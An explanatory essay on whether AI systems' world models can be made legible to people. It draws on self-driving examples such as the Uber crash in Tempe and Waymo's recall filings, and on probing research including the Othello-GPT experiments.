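# Whether an AI system's model of the world can be made legible to people

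## What is a machine's model of the world, and what does it mean to see it?

A machine that acts on its surroundings usually relies on some internal record of them. A driver-assistance system holds the positions of nearby cars, and a chatbot may hold inferences about the person typing. Researchers call such a record a world model, meaning an internal state that represents the state of some part of the world in a form that a simple function can read out. People who supervise these machines, ride in them or act on their advice need to know what the record contains and whether it is correct. A world model is legible if the people who need it can read it correctly in the time they have. A neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs through layers of arithmetic, with weights set by training. Making its world model legible takes work because the model, if there is one, lies somewhere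 among thousands of unlabelled numbers.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) defines the term in a way that experiments can test, using a hypothetical robot vacuum cleaner as an example. The robot's camera takes a picture of a living room, and a neural network turns the picture into motor commands. Somewhere in between, the network may encode the robot's position on a floor plan. The definition sets out what would have to be true for the network to encode that position.

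### The definition, step by step

The living room is the world, W, with all its furniture, dust and changing light. Nobody could write W down in full, and the definition does not require it. The camera is the observation function, α, which maps a state of the room to an image in the input space X. The network is a function, f, which maps that image to motor commands in the output space Y.

To look inside the network, we can split it in two at one of its layers. The first part, f₁, turns the image into an activation, which is the list of numbers a neural network computes at one layer for one input. The second part, f₂, turns the activation into motor commands. Z is the space in which the activations lie.

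That leaves the model itself, M, here the possible positions on the floor plan. Two functions lead to it. One, φ, starts from the room. A person with a tape measure could compute it, by finding that the robot stands 1.2 metres from the west wall and 3 metres from the south wall. The other, g, starts from the activation. Z contains the world model M if both routes arrive at the same position for any state w of the room:

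φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

So if someone photographs the room, runs the picture through the first part of the network and applies g, the result matches the position given by the tape measure. Real networks rarely compute anything perfectly, so Li and colleagues accept a good approximation instead of strict equality. They read an approximate match as evidence that a world model explains part of the network's behaviour, while rules of thumb may explain the rest.

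The definition is only meaningful if g is simple. If g could be any function, we could pick one, define φ as the whole chain from the room to g's output, and the equation would hold by construction. A milder version of this problem is more likely to fool an experimenter. The image contains enough information to work out where the robot is, so a large second network could compute the position from activations that merely carry the image along. The experimenter would then find a floor plan that g itself had produced. Li and colleagues therefore require g to come from a class of simple functions fixed in advance. The usual class is linear, so if the layer has 512 numbers, each coordinate on the floor plan must be a weighted sum of them. A stricter choice is to read off a single neuron. Researchers find the weights by training g on examples where they know the true position, and call the trained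 function a probe.

φ has to be simple too, and for a physical room that is hard to make precise. Li and colleagues fall back on functions that a person can describe in understandable terms, and they concede that this family is vague. The choice has a cost. A network could track the room in quantities that nobody has thought to measure, and a probe trained on floor-plan positions would not turn them up.

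A model can pass this test even if the network did nothing to build it. If the camera were on the ceiling and the robot were the only bright spot on a dark floor, a weighted sum of the pixel brightnesses would give the robot's coordinates. Finding those coordinates in the activations would then show only that the network passed on what was already in the picture. Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" when no function from the same simple class can read M straight from the input. A camera on the front of the robot, pointing at a sofa, almost certainly meets that condition, because no weighted sum of sofa pixels yields a position. A language model with the locations of cities in its activations may not meet it, because statistics on which words occur near which others already contain a rough linear model of geography, and the network may have taken its map from them. A parallel condition,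 "emergent", applies to the output. If the robot's task were to report its position, finding that position one layer earlier would be unsurprising.

Neither condition guarantees that the network uses the model. Half of the activation could hold a perfect floor plan while f₂ depends only on the other half. To test whether a world model is "causal", Li and colleagues simplify the output to one aspect, here the direction of travel, and ask whether the position on the floor plan predicts it. The convincing test is an intervention, changing an activation on purpose to see whether behaviour changes as predicted. If an experimenter edits the activation so that g outputs "at the doorway", the robot should steer as if it were at the doorway. Their real example is a 2017 network that predicted the next character in Amazon reviews and had a neuron that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network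 wrote negative text when researchers held that neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one. The neuron did not determine each character, so the model was causal but incomplete, and Li and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will find a complete one inside ChatGPT. They speculate that the most we can hope for in general-purpose systems is a "local" world model, which works for some kinds of input and has no explanatory power for others.

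Causality is probably the condition that matters most to anyone who wants to show the floor plan on a screen. If g recovered a position that didn't affect the motors, the screen would clearly show something irrelevant to where the robot goes next.

### Three things that share the name

This definition is deliberately minimal. It covers a represented state, a record of how things are, and leaves the effects of actions to future work. Much of the field uses "world model" to mean a simulator, which predicts what comes next from the current state and a possible action. A vacuum cleaner with a simulator could predict the result of a left turn before making it. Even people who mean a simulator disagree on the details. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of work on robotic manipulation, reports that the chipmaker Nvidia includes video generation in its definition, while other researchers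 emphasize predictions that depend on the action taken and prefer to predict compact internal representations rather than raw images. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, finds no consensus on what a world model fundamentally is. It separates models for understanding the present situation from models for predicting the future, and argues that understanding should come first, because a video generator can produce realistic futures and still fail to track hidden states that matter for control.

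The term "world model" can also refer to a module that engineers built for the purpose. Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *Dashboards for AI*, give the example of a Tesla's touchscreen, which shows the inferred state of the road ahead. A built module may hold a state, run a simulation or do both, but nobody has to search for it, because engineers decided to include it and chose what it would contain. Viégas and Wattenberg's hypothesis, which they call controversial, is that neural networks contain readable world models even where nobody put one. They point to ChatGPT in Portuguese, a language that often forces a speaker to choose a gender for the person addressed. In one dialogue, ChatGPT used masculine forms until the user mentioned wearing a dress, and then switched to feminine ones. That would fit an internal record of the user's gender that changed during the conversation. *Designing a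 Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes a working prototype that displays a chatbot's "user model" of this kind in real time.

A single system can fit one sense of "world model" but not another. Li and colleagues note that a network others call a world model, such as one that generates interactive environments, may not contain a world model under their definition. It may predict the next frame well without having any layer from which a simple function could recover the state of the scene.

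Sorting the candidates by the questions they can be used to answer may be more useful. Jacob Andreas of MIT proposed such a ranking, which Melanie Mitchell, a researcher on AI and cognition, explains in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* using models of the solar system. A look-up table returns memorised answers to a fixed set of questions. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be relative to one another tomorrow. A gravitational simulator can also show what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were five per cent heavier. The vacuum cleaner's floor plan is a map, so it shows the robot's position but not what would happen if the dog lay down in the doorway. Mitchell adds that all of these are tools for a user, so it matters how much work the user has to do to get an answer.

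### Having a model, reading it and being right

Whether a machine has a world model, whether people can read that model and whether it is accurate are separate questions, and good performance does not answer any of them. A cheap robot vacuum that turns at random whenever it hits something will eventually cover most of a floor without keeping any record of the room. In 2025, Quanta Magazine reported on a language model that researchers at Harvard and MIT had trained to give directions in Manhattan. Its directions between any two points were nearly perfect, but it had not learned a coherent map of the streets, and its performance collapsed when the researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random.

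A system with the better model can also get the worse score. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks the answer up in a table of past measurements and gets 83% of a test right. The other computes the distance from Newton's laws and gets 76%, because its formula leaves out air resistance. Someone who counted only correct answers would prefer the table, even though the formula represents how distance depends on time, which the table at best implies, and gives answers for times the table does not list.

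The floor plan may be in the activations, match the room and control the motors, yet people may still be unable to read it. This can happen because no one has trained a g to extract it, or because the phone app shows it as coordinates the owner doesn't understand.

Correctness is harder to pin down because the definition of a world model already requires some of it. Researchers fit g using cases where they know the robot's position, and they accept M only if the readout mostly matches the truth. A world model is therefore right most of the time, at least under the conditions of the test, but the owner wants to know whether it is right tonight. Suppose the readout puts the robot in the hall when it is in the kitchen. Either the network has computed the wrong position, or it has the right one and g has misread it. The readout alone doesn't show which error occurred, so the owner can't tell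 whether to improve the robot or the probe.

### Where a mismatch can arise

Mismatches can now arise among the world, the machine's model of it, the display or translation of that model, and the person's understanding. Suppose someone moves a chair from the window to the table while the robot is charging.

When the robot sets off, its floor plan still has the chair by the window, though the chair is now at the table. The robot steers around empty carpet and then runs into the chair legs. The app draws exactly what the floor plan holds, so it also shows the chair by the window. Because the app displays the model accurately, an owner standing in the room can see that the model is wrong. An owner checking the app from the office has nothing to compare it with.

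If the camera then detects the chair in its new place, the robot's model is correct and the robot steers clear. But if the app redraws its map only at the end of each run, the owner sees the robot swerve around a spot the map shows as empty and concludes that it is faulty. The opposite mismatch, in which the map is right and the robot's model is wrong, is worse. An app that took furniture positions from a separate ceiling camera would show the chair at the table while the robot's own floor plan still had it by the window, and the owner would get no warning of the collision. A verbal report can be wrong in the same way. A fluent report that the robot has registered the chair at the table, when nothing in its activations corresponds to a chair there, is a confabulation, meaning a fluent but false statement about a model's internal state or input.

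An owner can also misread a faithful display. If a grey square marks the chair, the owner may think it marks floor that the robot has yet to clean. A system presents its state in physical terms, while a person thinks in terms of goals. Norman (1986), in *Cognitive Engineering*, called the gap between the two the "gulf of evaluation". The designer can narrow it with better output, and the user can narrow it by learning to interpret that output. Norman's own refrigerator had two controls, labelled "freezer" and "fresh food". The labels were easy to read but gave the wrong idea of how the machine worked. He suspected that it had a single cooling mechanism and a single thermostat, so that each control affected both compartments. The result of any change took 24 hours to settle.

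The owner, the app and the robot's floor plan can all agree and still be wrong. For example, all three might place the chair by the window, where the owner last saw it, after it has been moved. Someone has to look at the room to check whether the floor plan is accurate.

### What the person has to understand

In research on people who operate machines, a mental model is a person's lasting understanding of how a system or task works, which the person uses to explain and predict it. In *On Looking into the Black Box*, Rouse and Morris (1985) based the classic definition on the purposes mental models serve, which they found to be the same across several fields: describing what a system is for and what it looks like, explaining how it works and what it is doing, and predicting what it will do next. They acknowledged that this definition does not fully separate mental models from knowledge in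 general, and they expected that researchers would never see people's mental models completely.

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening now, what it means and what will happen next. The definition comes from the engineer Mica Endsley, and the National Academies' *Situation Awareness in Human-AI Teams* (2022), a chapter of a US expert committee's study of human-AI teaming, builds on its three levels. An owner who notices that the robot has stopped has reached the first level. The second is realising that it stopped because its floor plan puts a chair in the way, and the third is foreseeing that it will leave a strip of carpet unswept. On this account, situation awareness changes from moment to moment within a more stable mental model. An owner can know that the robot maps by camera and corrects only what the camera sees, yet have no idea that it is in the hall with a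 wrong map. Another chapter of the same study, the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* (2022), instead includes the perception of current states in the mental model. The distinction is useful because an owner with a wrong idea of how the robot works needs training, while one with a wrong idea of where it is needs a live display.

The National Academies' *AI Transparency and Explainability* (2022) draws nearly the same line between two kinds of help a machine can give, transparency and explanation. Transparency, in the narrow sense of a display, means showing what a machine perceives, intends and expects while it works. An explanation says why a machine produced an output, usually afterwards. For example, a map in the app showing the chair and the planned route is transparency, while a message that evening telling the owner that the robot skipped a strip because its map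 had a chair there is an explanation. The committee thinks that people under time pressure will decide mainly from the live display, and that explanations will improve the mental models they bring to the next occasion. When people have time to read and think, both can directly inform the decision.

Researchers disagree about how much a live display can convey. Some hold that a live display is more necessary for machines that keep learning, because an operator's mental model of such a machine soon goes out of date. The committee reports that others think people in demanding military settings will be too busy to evaluate what an AI system shows them, and must come to understand the system beforehand, in training and briefings, or afterwards, in debriefings.

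## What can people see when the world model is a separate part of the system?

When engineers build a world model as a separate part of a machine, it keeps its contents in labelled variables, such as the position, speed and type of each nearby object. A program can log these variables or draw them on a screen without a probe. Self-driving cars are the best-documented example. Many have a modular design, which divides driving into stages, and each stage passes its result to the next in a format that people chose.

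*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes one such system, which Uber was testing on Volvo cars in 2018. In the sensing stage, a laser scanner (lidar) on the roof measured distances in every direction to more than 100 metres, and eight radars and eleven cameras covered the same surroundings. In the detection stage, software combined these data to find objects and classify each as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". The tracking stage followed each object over time and calculated its heading and speed. The prediction stage generated possible paths for the object from its past positions and a goal typical of its class. For example, the goal for a vehicle in a traffic lane was normally to continue along that lane. The planning stage then adjusted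 the car's steering and speed to avoid those paths.

The car also relied on a map. Uber's staff had driven each route by hand to record its kerbs, lane markings and signals, and the car compared live sensor data with this map to work out where it was. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, says its cars locate themselves in a similar way.

A list of objects covers only what the software has managed to pick out as an object. Many robots therefore also keep an occupancy grid, a technique that Hans Moravec and Alberto Elfes developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s. The grid divides the ground into small cells and stores, for each cell, the probability that something occupies it. Programmers usually store the probability p as log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because each new reading then requires only an addition:

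new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(q / (1 − q))

Here q is the probability that the cell is occupied, based on the latest reading alone. Suppose a cell starts with a probability of 0.5, which is a log-odds of 0, and the lidar detects something there with q = 0.7. The reading adds ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85, to the log-odds. After three such detections, the log-odds are about 2.54, which means odds of about 12.7 to 1 and a probability of 12.7 / 13.7, or about 0.93.

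The addition is valid only if the readings' errors are independent. A shiny surface that produced the same false echo three times would also take the cell to 0.93. The grid can also be slow to reflect changes. If someone carried away a chair after those three detections, the robot would need three readings of 0.3 to bring the cell back to 0.5, and until then the grid would still show the cell as more likely occupied than empty. An engineer who draws the grid as a picture, with darker squares for higher probabilities, can spot either error by comparing it with the room. The basic grid does not record what an object is or where it is going, both of which Uber's car got wrong in Tempe, Arizona.

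### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. An operator was in the driver's seat to supervise the car. The car's sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash, and the NTSB used its logs to reconstruct how the system classified her and where it predicted she would go.

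| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
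| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The changing labels would have done less harm if the software had kept using her earlier positions to predict her path. Each time the label changed, however, it stopped using them and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. If the label then held for a moment, the software assigned her the usual goal of a vehicle or bicycle in a lane, which is to follow the lane. The prediction therefore kept switching between an object standing still and one moving along the road beside the car, neither of which would have crossed in front of it.

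Even if Uber's software had classified the woman as a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross. It assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk, although it could have predicted a crossing from her measured speed if it had kept that classification for long enough.

At 1.5 seconds before impact the car planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds it no longer could. The software then delayed braking for one second. Uber had introduced this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The first alert sounded when the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact.

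The operator could not have followed any of this on her tablet, which showed only the route and the car's movement. She was looking down, towards where she had put her phone, for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat beside the operator with a laptop, monitoring the car's path and noting unusual events. Uber removed the second employee after the tablet made note-taking simple enough for one operator.

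A better display would probably not have helped an operator who was looking elsewhere, and an attentive one could have seen the pedestrian through the windscreen. When police repeated the scene four nights later, an officer driving the same car could make out a person at the edge of the road when the car was 637 feet from the point of impact. But an operator could not have seen through the windscreen that the car was not predicting that the pedestrian would cross. An attentive operator who knew this would have had a reason to brake at once instead of waiting for the car to brake. A later section covers experiments on whether drivers use displays in this way.

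The engineers had months to study the same data and could understand them. Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes, and to treat crossing mid-block as a possible goal for a pedestrian. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 predicted the victim's path 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. That version also classified her correctly as a pedestrian, so the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of keeping past positions.

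### What passengers and drivers see now

Robotaxis have shown their passengers more than Uber's car showed its operator. Fortune (2017) reported that Waymo's screen marked construction zones and individual cones, and displayed messages such as "yielding to pedestrians" when the car stopped. Waymo (2019) described the screen as a simplified view of what the sensors detected, with messages explaining what the car was doing.

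Waymo simplified the display to reassure riders as well as to save space, and reassuring riders is a different aim from helping them find errors. In Google Design's *Trusting Driverless Cars*, an interview from the first months of Waymo's paid service, Waymo's design lead, Ryan Powell, explained that the screen drew pedestrians and cyclists from the lidar's laser points because riders liked to see arms and legs moving. Waymo had tried drawing other cars the same way, but lasers reflect only off the surfaces that face them, so these cars looked half finished. The designers worried that riders would doubt how well the system understood its surroundings, so they replaced the points with flat blue rectangles. A complete rectangle is easier to read, and it may well have matched the Waymo car's estimate of where the other vehicle was, but it hid the fact that the Waymo car had measured only one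 side of that vehicle.

Waymo's newest cabin puts more emphasis on comfort. *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) describes three screens that can show trip status, music and cabin controls, and a Calm Mode that dims the screen and leaves very little trip information. Passengers can also talk to Gemini, Google's assistant, but it has no access to real-time driving data. If a passenger asked why the car had just braked, Gemini could not consult the car's world model, so any specific answer would be a guess.

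Tesla's screen is meant for a driver who may have to take over. *The System Model and the User Model* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) describes it as a simplified film of the surroundings, with cars, lanes, pedestrians and even rubbish bins. At traffic lights, the cars on the screen sometimes flickered or jumped between lanes. Viégas and Wattenberg consider this useful because it reminds drivers that the car models its surroundings imperfectly. A smoother display would have removed that reminder without improving the car's model.

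It is hard to tell whether either screen draws on the same data as the planner. Waymo's descriptions connect its screen to the sensors but leave open whether the planner uses the same objects, positions and labels. For Tesla, *All Tesla FSD Visualizations and What They Mean*, a guide on the enthusiast site Not Tesla App, reports that the display does not correspond one-to-one with what the car can detect and use, although Tesla keeps the two close. One version it covers displayed any unidentified object as a generic pile of debris, so drivers could see that something was there but not its shape. The guide describes older software. Tesla has since moved to a single network that turns camera input into driving commands, and such a design may have no object list for the screen and the planner to share.

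### What recall filings reveal about perception

Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026, and these failures are a good test of how much outsiders can learn about a commercial car's world model. Waymo explained the first group in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. According to the report, in six separate events in Phoenix in April, cars "did not recognize" signs closing a ramp and drove past them into construction zones. This describes a failure of perception, but it is too brief to show whether the software missed the signs altogether or detected them and failed to classify them as closures.

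In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked off a closed lane. Waymo attributed this to the software wrongly giving priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". If a car's world model included the closed lane and the car entered it to avoid something else, the fault was in planning. If the closed lane was missing from the model, the planner may have worked well with bad information. Waymo's "and/or" leaves unclear which of these happened in any of the seven cars.

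Waymo gave a more specific account of a flood. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road in April that detected flood water it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. This account places the error after perception, because the car detected the hazard but did not stop for it. A similar statement about each car in the Bay Area would have resolved the ambiguity.

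The June software update for construction zones was meant to improve both recognition and priorities, but the problem continued. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, which led to a recall of 4,488 vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, and took its cars off freeways while it worked on a remedy. In a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the company said the recall was meant to improve how the cars navigate closed lanes, which again describes their behaviour but doesn't mention perception.

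The second November recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The car may have dropped the officer from its world model, or it may have kept the officer and discarded the instruction. Waymo presumably has logs that show which happened, as Uber did for the Tempe crash. A modular design makes it possible to find out, but only for people with access to the logs.

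### One network from camera to steering

In 2016, engineers at Nvidia trained a network to turn the image from a car's front camera directly into a steering command, which is the end-to-end approach in its simplest form. They trained it on images paired with what human drivers had done, without labels for lanes or pedestrians. If the car in Tempe had worked this way, investigators would have had the images, the steering commands and a large set of unlabelled activations. They could not have filled in the middle column of the table above, and engineers could not have corrected the rule about past positions, because there would have been no such rule.

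Tesla now builds its driving software on a much larger network of this kind. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* contrasts a Waymo, which builds a detailed 3D model from lidar, radar and cameras, with a Tesla Cybercab, which has only eight cameras and a neural network. In Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, argues that the network can learn subtle value judgements from real driving. Someone writing a planner by hand would need a rule for whether to drive through a deep puddle or cross into an empty oncoming lane, and another for every similar choice. An interface between modules also discards information. If the perception stage passes on only "pedestrian, 1.4 metres per second", the planner can't account for the fact that the pedestrian was looking at a phone.

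Engineers recover some of what people lose by attaching auxiliary output layers to the driving network and training them to report things people can check, such as the positions of other vehicles, lane edges or an occupancy grid. Elluswamy has presented such outputs for Tesla's network, including 3D occupancy and descriptions in words. Training on these tasks can also improve the driving, since a network that has to locate pedestrians is more likely to develop features that help it avoid them.

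How much a readable output can show about the car's decisions depends on where it sits in the network. An extra layer on a side branch may report a pedestrian whom the steering ignores, so the model need not be causal in Li and colleagues' sense. If the readable output is instead the only route to the planner, the car cannot react to anything missing from it. This design ties the steering to what people can read, but it also brings back the narrow interface that end-to-end designers wanted to remove. UniAD, a research system from 2023, combined features of both designs. Its tracking, mapping and prediction stages each produced readable results but passed richer lists of numbers to the planner, so the readable results only summarize what the planner received. Engineers trained the whole chain together. The next section covers how researchers can probe driving and robot-control networks that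 have no extra outputs.

### Videos, vectors and programs

The cars described so far mostly display the present state of the road. A simulator can also be a separate part of a system, and designers can choose what form its predictions take, for example when a pedestrian has just walked behind a parked van.

A simulator that renders video would show the van and, a second later, perhaps the pedestrian stepping out in front of it. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, generates scenes that a user can move through at 24 frames per second and that stay largely consistent for a few minutes. In 2026 Waymo introduced a simulator built on it that produces both camera images and lidar data, for testing its cars in situations they rarely encounter. People need no special training to watch such a prediction. But each video shows only one possible future, and in the next sample the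 pedestrian might wait behind the van. The video also has no labelled variable for "pedestrian behind van", so if nobody emerges, a viewer cannot tell whether the simulator predicted that she would wait or stopped representing her.

Predictors in the JEPA family (joint-embedding predictive architecture, which the AI researcher Yann LeCun proposed in 2022) output activations rather than images. An encoder network turns the current video frames into an activation. A predictor network then uses that activation and a proposed action to compute the activation that later frames should produce. Training reduces the distance between the predicted and real activations, with safeguards to stop the encoder from giving every scene the same activation, which would make the predictions perfect but useless. Because the system doesn't have to predict images, it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the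 movement of leaves. To plan, a robot encodes a photograph of its goal, tries out many actions in the predictor and chooses the one whose predicted activation is closest to the goal's.

Predicting representations instead of images saves a great deal of computation. When Meta tested its V-JEPA 2 on robot arms in 2025, planning an action took about 16 seconds, compared with about four minutes for a planner that used a video-generating model from Nvidia. But these predictions aren't images that a person can look at. To learn whether the predictor still represents a pedestrian hidden behind a van, someone has to train a probe or a separate network that turns activations back into images, and that network can add plausible details that weren't in the activations.

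The third option is a program. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind gave a language model the rules of a game and some recorded play, and had it write Python code that computes the legal moves and the state that follows each one. A conventional search algorithm then used the code to choose moves. The researchers could replay recorded games through the program, find the move where its state differed from the real one, and have the language model correct the code. For the pedestrian, such a program might contain a line that keeps a hidden person in the list of objects for ten seconds, and a reader could see that line and dispute whether ten seconds is the right length of time.

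Program code is the most precise of the three, but only for readers who know the programming language. A passenger would learn more from the video. Code also needs clean inputs. A board game's variables are already defined, but on a street another module has to detect a pedestrian before the code can apply to her. In Tempe, the program would have received the wrong labels.

### The price of readability

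Whether to accept worse performance for a readable model depends partly on how much people can do with what they read. Suppose a readable driving system crashes 10 per cent more often per mile than an unreadable one. Engineers would have to use its logs to prevent one in eleven of its crashes to match the unreadable system, assuming that system did not improve in the meantime. Judging by the Tempe case, a gain of that size is possible early in development, when one misguided rule can affect a whole class of situations. It is less plausible for a mature system whose remaining failures have little in common.

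The Tempe crash also shows one disadvantage of a readable model. The categories "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" made the log easy to understand, but they were also part of the reason the car failed, because the software discarded the pedestrian's previous movements each time it reclassified her. A network without such categories might have learned to respond to any object moving towards its lane, but it might also have had a different defect that no one could identify afterwards.

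Recent systems suggest that making the world model readable may not reduce performance much. In December 2025 Waymo described a design that trains its components together and passes learned activations between them, as an end-to-end system would, but also produces explicit objects and road layouts that engineers can use to check the car's decisions. By the company's figures, which Rivers cites, its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That comparison doesn't show whether the cars would do even better without the explicit objects, but it does show that a car with a readable layer can drive well. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, also from 2025, writes out its reasoning before it plans a path, and in difficult cases it planned up to 12 per cent more accurately than a version that produced only the path. Google DeepMind's game-playing programs matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, a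 language model choosing moves directly, in nine games out of ten.

These results come from different tasks, and the game programs had the advantage of a world with exact rules. Still, the results suggest that readability reduces performance least when the readable part helps the system do its task, as the game code helps the search algorithm, or when the system also passes along more detailed information, as Waymo's does alongside its list of objects. In the second case, performance suffers little because the planner does not have to rely on the readable part. This also means that an engineer who finds a pedestrian correctly listed there still has to check that the planner took her into account.

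## Can a world model be found inside a network that was not designed to have one?

A network that turns camera images directly into steering commands has no list of objects, but it may still keep track of a pedestrian in its activations. Researchers look for such hidden world models with probes, then edit the activations to test whether the network's behaviour depends on what the probes found. The most closely studied case is a small network that predicts moves in a board game. Results for language models and robots are more recent and less certain.

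### How probing works

Suppose we want to know whether the robot vacuum cleaner's network represents which room the robot is in. We let the robot run around the flat, save the activation of one layer at many moments, and note whether the robot was in the kitchen or the hall each time. A computer then finds weights that make the weighted sum of the activation's numbers positive for the kitchen and negative for the hall.

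Real activations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the weights are (1, −1) and the current activation is (2.0, 0.5), the score is

1 × 2.0 + (−1) × 0.5 = 1.5

The score is positive, so the probe puts the robot in the kitchen.

A good score on the examples used to fit the probe proves little. With 512 numbers in each activation and only 400 examples, a computer can almost always find weights that fit any labels, even ones assigned by tossing a coin. We therefore test the probe on data that wasn't used to fit it. For the robot, this data should come from whole new runs, because two moments a tenth of a second apart in the same run are nearly identical.

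The probe may also have learned to compute the answer itself instead of finding it in the network. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this called a control task. The experimenter gives each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe that learns arbitrary labels about as well as real ones is powerful enough to succeed without relying much on what the network represents. Another common control is to probe an untrained copy of the network with random weights.

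A further comparison is with a probe on the raw input, which shows how much the input already gives away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns this comparison into a scale. The floor is the best score anyone could get from some simple part of the input, the ceiling is the best score from all of it, and the gap between them is the headroom. What counts is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

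share = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg trained small networks to pool the results of simulated scientific studies. Relative to the information available in the data, the networks did as well on an unfamiliar kind of data as on the familiar kind. The probe's score for the quantity in question fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on the unfamiliar data, but those data contained less information, and the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The score's share of the range between floor and ceiling was (0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01), or 0.78, on the familiar data and (0.40 − 0.09) / (0.47 − 0.09), or 0.82, on the unfamiliar data.

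None of these comparisons shows that the network uses the information, so the last step is an intervention. In the two-number example, the smallest edit that reverses the score is a reflection, which here means subtracting 1.5 times the direction (1, −1):

(2.0, 0.5) − 1.5 × (1, −1) = (0.5, 2.0)

The new score is 0.5 − 2.0 = −1.5, which indicates the hall. The two numbers still add up to 2.5, so the edit does not change anything the network encodes in their sum. We then run the remaining layers on the edited activation. If the robot steers as it would in the hall, its steering depends on what the probe read. If it still steers as it would in the kitchen, either its steering does not depend on this information or the network has a second copy that the edit did not change.

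### The Othello experiment

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can therefore change several squares, so anyone who has only a list of moves must work through all the captures to know what the board looks like.

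In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model received each game as a list of squares and learned to predict the next one. The researchers did not give it the rules or a board, or tell it which squares were neighbours. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Memorising games could not explain this accuracy. Othello has four possible opening moves, and when the researchers removed every game that began with one of them from the training data, a quarter of all possible games, the error rate rose only to 0.02%.

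They then trained probes to report whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% they got wrong on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe, which is a small network with one hidden layer, got only 1.7% wrong at its best layer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that such a probe may itself have computed the board. The same kind of probe got about 26% of squares wrong on the untrained network, which is some reassurance. It doesn't settle the matter, since training might only have arranged the moves in a way that made the board easier for the probe to compute.

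The edits are stronger evidence. The researchers chose a square, for example one with a white disc, and adjusted the activation in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed to black. They had to repeat the edit at each later layer, because those layers would otherwise have restored information about the original board. Then they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edits. On 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the average was 0.06. Those boards could not have appeared in training, so the network must have worked out the legal moves from the edited board.

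Li, Hopkins and colleagues also used these edits to make pictures that a person could read. For a given predicted move, they changed each square in turn and coloured it by how much the change lowered the move's probability. In the network trained on random games, the highlighted squares were almost always the ones that made the move legal. A second network, trained on championship games, also depended on many other squares, as expected if it had learned something about strategy. The researchers suggest that an experienced player could guess from the first set of pictures what the network's training had rewarded.

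### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to label discs as black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A linear probe trained on these labels classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% for one trained on black and white.

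If a positive score means "mine", it means a black disc on Black's turns and a white disc on White's. To recover the old colour labels, a probe would have to reverse the sign of the score every other move. A weighted sum cannot do this, which is why it failed with those labels. "Mine" and "yours" are more convenient categories for the network because they make the rule for a legal move the same for both players.

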